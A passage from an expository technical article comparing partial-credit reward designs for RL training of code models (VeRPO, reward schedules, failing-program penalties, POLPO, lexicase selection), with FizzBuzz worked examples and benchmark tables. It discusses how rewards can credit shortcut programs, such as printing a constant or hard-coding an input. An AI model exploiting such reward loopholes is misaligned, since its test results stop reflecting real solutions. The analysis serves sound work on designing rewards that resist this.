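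Their method, VeRPO, also divides each weight by an estimate of how many tests have a similar solve rate:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha\rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j)+\delta}, \qquad \hat N(\rho_j) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\rho_j-\rho_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $\rho_j$ is the solve rate of test $j$ in the current rollout group, $\alpha$ sets how strongly the weights favour hard tests, $\sigma$ determines which solve rates count as similar, and $\delta$ is a small constant. The division gives a cluster of equally hard tests about the same total weight however many tests it contains. In the example, the 100 easy tests now have a total weight of 0.15 and the 10 hard ones 0.67. The first program earns 0.14 and the second 0.41.

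The correction does not change the pass-rate order of a rollout group made up of B, C, D and E. On each of the 60 tests, exactly two of these four programs pass, so every test has a solve rate of 0.5 and the same weight.

The weights differ once the policy favours one kind of program. The table shows a group with five copies of B and one each of C, D and E. The 56 tests that B passes have a solve rate of 0.75, and the four it fails have a solve rate of 0.25. The calculation uses the settings from Wang and colleagues' worked examples, with $\alpha = 2$ and $\sigma$ equal to half the standard deviation of the solve rates. The advantage here is a program's reward minus the group's average reward.

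| Program | Copies | Advantage, pass rate | Advantage, VeRPO weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | +0.22 | −0.10 |
| C | 1 | −0.18 | −0.19 |
| D | 1 | −0.25 | +0.38 |
| E | 1 | −0.65 | +0.29 |

Program D, which has all three branches, goes from a negative advantage to the largest positive one. But E also gets a large positive advantage for printing one word, while B, which needs only one more branch, becomes less likely. The weights reward any program that passes tests the others fail, whether it contains the difficult part of a solution or just prints a constant that happens to be correct.

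VeRPO therefore doesn't rely on the weighted tests alone. It adds a second advantage based on whether the program passes the whole suite:

$$A = A_{\text{all}} + \beta A_{\text{tests}}.$$

Wang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 and did not divide by the standard deviation. In their main experiments, Qwen3-8B had up to four attempts at each problem. The reward used to compute $A_{\text{all}}$ was 0 for failure and $0.95^t$ for success on attempt $t$, which slightly favours early success. The table shows pass@1 in per cent after training with the full method and with only parts of it.

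| Reward | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard all-pass reward | 31.6 | 30.5 | 43.3 |
| Pass rate | 29.4 | 29.6 | 43.5 |
| Difficulty weights only | 35.2 | 30.3 | 41.6 |
| Difficulty weights with the density correction | 37.6 | 31.1 | 45.2 |
| VeRPO's all-pass term only | 34.7 | 30.6 | 44.3 |
| Full VeRPO | 40.4 | 33.1 | 45.7 |

The full VeRPO method beats the standard all-pass reward by 8.8 points on Codeforces, but only part of that gain comes from partial credit. VeRPO's all-pass term, which gives no partial credit, beats the standard reward by 3.1 points on its own, perhaps because it favours early success. Adding the weighted tests gains another 5.8 points.

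The density correction seems to matter. When Wang and colleagues combined the all-pass term with either the plain pass rate or difficulty weights alone, the result scored between 35 and 36 on Codeforces, barely above the all-pass term by itself. They also write that difficulty weights without the correction did worse than the standard all-pass reward. That is true on LiveCodeBench and both versions of BigCodeBench, but on Codeforces these weights scored 3.6 points higher.

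These results are more favourable to weighting than those of Li and colleagues, but the experiments differ in too many ways to identify the reason. VeRPO recalculates its weights for every group, corrects for the number of similar tests and includes an all-pass term. Multiple attempts also seem to help it. VeRPO's average lead over the all-pass reward across six benchmark scores was 3.1 points when the model had up to four attempts, but 1.3 points when it had only one in both training and evaluation. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 3.5 points on average. The comparisons have no error bars, so the single-attempt result in particular needs repeating.

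### Changing the reward during training

Partial credit should be most useful early in training, when programs that pass every test are rare. A developer could therefore start by rewarding the pass rate, then reward only programs that pass every test once the model writes them more often.

Li and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model with the pass rate as the reward for the first 256 of 768 updates and the all-pass reward for the rest. The model scored 40.6% on pass@1 and 57.8% on pass@16. Using the all-pass reward throughout gave 40.6% and 57.6%, and the difference in pass@16 amounts to less than one of the 403 test problems. Switching rewards did better on pass@16 than using the pass rate throughout, which gave 55.6%, but each result comes from a single run.

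DELTA follows the same kind of schedule. According to Li and colleagues, its developers used it on synthetic tasks to get a model to discover algorithms it could not use before, and they did not study the pass rate as the only reward.

The timing of the switch to an all-pass reward matters if partial credit first makes correct programs rarer. In the three-program example of stalling, the chance of writing the correct program fell from 1% to about 0.3% before it recovered. At 1%, about 15% of groups of 16 contain a correct program, but at 0.3% only about 5% do. A developer who switched at the low point would therefore start the all-pass phase with about a third as many groups to learn from as at the beginning. The developer could not detect this from the average pass rate, which rises while the correct program becomes rarer.

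In *Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models (WIP)*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) used the opposite schedule, moving from a binary reward to partial credit. They trained DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, which is small enough to run on a single GPU. They gave partial credit in stages, for valid syntax, running without a crash, and producing output. A separate part of the reward used an automatic check of the code to discourage unsafe shortcuts.

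The model had one attempt at each of 100 programming problems in the evaluation. After the scheduled training, 63% of its programs had valid syntax, compared with 27% for a model trained with partial credit from the start. A model trained only with the binary reward did worse than one without any reinforcement learning.

The schedule therefore produced more programs that run, but the paper measures success by whether a program passes at least one test. The trained model achieved this on 9% of the problems. Passing one test can be as easy as printing a constant, so this figure is weak evidence of complete solutions. It is also unclear why the schedule worked. Since so few programs passed even one test after training, very few can have passed every test at the beginning, and the binary phase must have had little to reinforce.

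### Keeping partial credit below success

When the reward is the pass rate, B earns 0.93 and A earns 1, so finishing the program adds only 0.07. A simple fix is to multiply the pass rate of every program that fails any test by a small factor. With a factor of 0.2, A still earns 1, while B earns 0.19, C 0.11, D 0.09 and E 0.01. The order of the programs stays the same, but the gap between A, the correct program, and B grows to 0.81.

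This makes the reward better at ranking policies. Under the plain pass rate, a policy that writes either A or E outranks one that always writes B only if it writes A more than 93% of the time. With the factor of 0.2, that threshold falls to 17.6%. The reward still ranks some policies differently from the success rate as long as failing programs earn different rewards.

The gap also changes the updates, as the GRPO advantages for a group of all five programs show.

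| Program | Pass rate | Pass rate × 0.2 for failing programs | All-pass reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.18 | +1.98 | +2.00 |
| B | +0.98 | −0.26 | −0.50 |
| C | −0.20 | −0.48 | −0.50 |
| D | −0.39 | −0.51 | −0.50 |
| E | −1.57 | −0.73 | −0.50 |

Program B no longer gains from being almost correct when a correct program is available. It still loses less than the other incorrect programs, so the update keeps some of the information in the test results.

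In a group without A, the factor has no effect under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. B, C, D and E have the same advantages as under the plain pass rate, so the update still makes C more likely and D less likely. With RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, B's advantage falls from 0.58 to 0.12. So a developer who wants partial credit to have less influence in these groups must change the algorithm as well as the reward.

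Even when a correct program is present, a factor of 0.2 doesn't always push B down. In a group with one A, one B and 14 copies of E, the average reward is 0.09, so B still gains with a reward of 0.19. A factor of $1/N$ or less prevents this in a group of $N$ programs, because one full-pass program brings the average to at least $1/N$ and every failing program earns less than that. For groups of 16, that means a factor of at most 0.0625.

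*Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (Liu and Xie, 2026) builds a gap of this kind into a more complicated reward. The model solves a mathematics problem by splitting it into smaller questions, writing a Python function for most of them and reporting a final answer. "Correct" here means that the final answer is right, even if some functions fail their tests.

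The reward has four main parts:

- up to 0.25 for following the required format
- up to 1.80 for functions that run, pass their tests and fit together
- 0.75 if the reported answer matches the program's own output
- 1.50 if the reported answer is correct

If the answer is wrong, the second part of the reward counts for only a quarter of its value. A wrong answer can therefore earn at most $0.25 + 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.45$, while a correct answer in a valid format earns at least 1.60. Without this reduction, a wrong answer could earn up to 2.80.

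Liu and Xie point out that the guarantee covers only the total reward, not the advantages of individual tokens. Their training method rewards each function separately and compares that reward with those for the same function in the group's other attempts. By their formula, a function in an attempt with a wrong final answer can receive 0.96 or more, while the same function in an attempt with a correct answer can receive as little as 0.75. The update may then favour the function from the failed attempt. This can be useful if that function is right and the mistake is elsewhere, but it means a gap in the total reward does not control every part of the update.

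On 400 test problems, the model's accuracy rose from 43.25% after supervised training to 67.50% after reinforcement learning. The paper compares stages of training and doesn't include a version without the gap, so it can't show how much the gap contributed.

### Training only on dominance

Weights, schedules and gaps all still impose some ordering on incomparable programs while partial credit is in use. Yamashita and colleagues avoid this with Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO), which learns only that a program should rank above the programs it dominates.

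The paper's example has three programs and three tests. Program $y_1$ passes the first two tests, $y_2$ passes only the third, and $y_3$ passes only the first. Program $y_1$ therefore dominates $y_3$, while $y_2$ is incomparable with both. The pass-rate reward is 2/3 for $y_1$ and 1/3 for each of the others, so training on it makes $y_2$ less likely. The all-pass reward gives no signal because no program passes all three tests.

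POLPO gives each program a score that measures how much more probable it has become since the start of training:

$$s_i = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original one and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. It then uses the Plackett–Luce model, a standard way to turn scores into probabilities of rankings. The model fills a ranking from the top, each time choosing among the remaining programs with probability proportional to $e^{s_i}$.

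Three of the six possible rankings put $y_1$ above $y_3$. In these, $y_2$ comes first, second or last. POLPO adds up their probabilities, and the score of $y_2$ cancels:

$$p(y_1 \text{ above } y_3) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_3}}.$$

Training raises the logarithm of this probability. The update pushes $y_1$ up and $y_3$ down. It does not push $y_2$ directly, but the probability of $y_2$ may still change because the programs share the model's parameters. With more programs, POLPO adds up the probabilities of all rankings that agree with every dominance relation in the group. The software computes this sum exactly without listing the rankings, and the computation added less than 0.1% to training time in the coding experiments.

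At the start of training all scores are zero, and the direct pushes on the FizzBuzz programs are as follows.

| Program | Group without A | Group with A |
|---|---|---|
| A | – | +0.8 |
| B | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| D | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| E | −0.5 | −0.7 |

In the group without A, POLPO makes B more likely because B dominates C, and D more likely because D dominates E. The pass rate had made C slightly more likely and D slightly less likely, so POLPO corrects the doubtful part of that update. But it still makes B and D more likely when A is present, so it could also help a policy settle on partly correct programs.

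Dominance doesn't prove progress either. If a programmer adds a special case to C that returns "FizzBuzz" for the input 15, the new program dominates C, even though the special case doesn't implement any general rule of the game.

### POLPO on FizzBuzz

Yamashita and colleagues first tested POLPO on their FizzBuzz template. They varied how many divisors the policy could choose from, and again counted how many of five runs reached a 90% probability of writing a correct program. The table's third column gives the average number of correct programs that choosing at random would produce in a whole run.

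| Divisors available | Possible programs | Correct by chance | All-pass reward | Pass-rate reward | POLPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 15 | 74,088 | 13.8 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2 to 30 | 658,503 | 1.6 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2 to 60 | 5,545,233 | 0.2 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The all-pass reward works only when the policy finds correct programs by luck. POLPO succeeded in every run and needed only about 82,000 samples on average in the smallest search space and 96,500 in the largest.

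The experiment also included two other games, one with the divisors 3 and 7 and one with 3 and 11, again with all divisors from 2 to 60 available. POLPO succeeded in all five runs of each game. With 3 and 11, the pass-rate runs passed an average of 98.07% of the tests after 153,600 samples, but their probability of passing the test for 33 was only 0.03%, compared with 99.28% for POLPO.

Two programs that the policy can write suggest why. The first checks whether the input is divisible by 3, then by 11, then by 33, with the right word for each. It passes 59 of the 60 tests, failing only on 33, because the first branch catches that input and returns "Fizz". The second checks for divisibility by 33, then by 3, then by 33 again instead of 11. It passes 56 tests, failing on 11, 22, 44 and 55.

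The first program has the higher pass rate, even though it needs changes to two branches, because the check for 33 must come first, and the second program needs a change to only one. The two programs are incomparable, so POLPO ranks neither above the other, and the policy can keep the check for 33 first while it learns the missing branch.

In Yamashita and colleagues' experiment, POLPO's dominance order itself made a difference. To isolate its effect, they also ran POLPO with programs ranked by pass rate, and this version failed in two of the five runs with the divisors 3 and 11. Another version, which only ranked correct programs above all others, never succeeded in the largest search space because it had nothing to compare until the policy wrote a correct program.

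### POLPO with language models

The gains were smaller with language models. The table shows the percentage of test problems on which the model's program passed every test. Each MBPP figure is an average of three training runs, and each APPS figure comes from one run. DPO (direct preference optimization), an older method that learns from pairs of outputs, used every pair in which one program dominates the other.

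| Method | MBPP, Qwen3-0.6B | MBPP, Qwen3-4B | APPS, introductory problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, all-pass reward | 41.5 ± 1.0 | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 23.6 |
| GRPO, pass-rate reward | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 66.6 ± 0.5 | 23.3 |
| DPO on dominance pairs | 39.7 ± 2.3 | 66.3 ± 0.8 | 21.7 |
| GRPO with POLPO's starting pushes | 40.5 ± 0.4 | 66.2 ± 0.4 | – |
| POLPO, correct programs above all others | 39.9 ± 1.7 | 66.4 ± 0.7 | – |
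| POLPO, programs ranked by pass rate | 42.0 ± 1.9 | 67.4 ± 2.1 | – |
| POLPO | 44.7 ± 0.6 | 67.9 ± 0.8 | 25.9 |

POLPO has the highest score in every column. On APPS, it also beat the strongest of the other methods tested, which scored 24.3%. After training on AceCode problems, it solved three to seven more problems than the best alternative on three of four external test sets and tied on the fourth.

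Yamashita and colleagues conclude that the improvement seems to need both the dominance order and the ranking likelihood. The MBPP experiments support this less firmly than the FizzBuzz ones. Each MBPP problem has only three tests, so programs with different results are rarely incomparable. At most about 7% of the smaller model's groups and 2% of the larger model's contained both a dominance relation and an incomparable pair with different results. In nearly all the other groups, ranking by dominance and ranking by pass rate give the same comparisons. The 2.7-point difference between those two versions of POLPO for the smaller model must therefore come from a small share of the groups, chance, or both.

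Differences in learning rate, which sets the size of each update, complicate two other comparisons. For the main methods, the researchers chose the rate by testing several values on problems held out from training. But they reused GRPO's rates, which were 2.5 to 5 times lower than POLPO's, for the GRPO version with POLPO's starting pushes and for the version whose only ranking rule is to put correct programs first. These two versions' weaker results may partly reflect smaller updates.

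APPS is a better test of the ordering because its problems have more tests and all methods used the same learning rate on it. In 14% to 23% of the groups on APPS and AceCode, some programs dominated others and some were incomparable. But the researchers did not run the pass-rate version of POLPO on either collection, and they trained each method only once.

POLPO also helped when the tests were instructions about the form of an answer. On IFM5, a set of prompts with up to five such instructions each, it met all of them on 61.3% of prompts, compared with 57.1% for the pass-rate reward. DPO on the same dominance pairs reached 61.0%, so most of the gain did not depend on POLPO's ranking likelihood.

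### When no program dominates another

POLPO provides no training signal for a group in which no program dominates another, even if the programs pass different tests. For example, it provides none for a group containing only B and D. Yamashita and colleagues name this lack of signal as the method's main limitation.

In POLPO's coding experiments, which used eight programs per group, at most about 1% of groups had different test results but no program that dominated another. POLPO more often lacked a signal because all eight programs had identical results, in which case the pass rate gives no signal either. On APPS, the share of groups with a signal fell from about 76% to 54% during training with POLPO. On the same problems, the share stayed between 69% and 79% in the run with the pass-rate reward and between about 39% and 48% in the all-pass run.

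POLPO is also vulnerable to faulty tests. Suppose the FizzBuzz suite wrongly expects "Fizz" for the input 30. Program B now passes a test that the correct program A fails, so A no longer dominates B and POLPO has no basis for ranking A above B. The pass rate still ranks A higher, because A passes 59 tests and B passes 57. One wrong expected output can remove the most useful comparison in a group, while it changes the number of passed tests only slightly. The experiments did not measure how POLPO performs with unreliable tests.

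### Lexicase selection

Genetic programming, an older approach to program synthesis, involves a similar choice. It keeps a population of programs, selects some as parents and makes new programs by changing or combining them. The simplest way to select parents is by the number of tests they pass.

Lexicase selection compares programs one test at a time instead of by their total score. To choose each parent, it puts the tests in a random order and starts with the whole population. It keeps only the programs that do best on the first test, then those among them that do best on the second, and so on until one program remains. If several remain after the last test, it chooses one at random.

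In a population of B, C, D and E, lexicase selection never chooses C or E. Whenever C survives a test, so does B, and some later test eliminates C. The same is true of E and D. The first test that separates B from D decides between them. B passes it if the input is divisible by neither 3 nor 5, and D passes it if the input is divisible by both. There are 32 tests of the first kind and 4 of the second, so selection chooses B eight times in nine and D once in nine.

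Like POLPO, lexicase selection always respects dominance. But it must pick a single parent, so it still chooses between incomparable programs, and the number of tests of each kind affects each program's chance of being chosen. Selecting the program that passes the most tests would always choose B, while lexicase selection sometimes chooses D.

Genetic programming can then repair D's last line directly, because the population stores each program separately. Training can make a language model more likely to write D, but every update also changes the parameters the model uses to write B and all its other programs.
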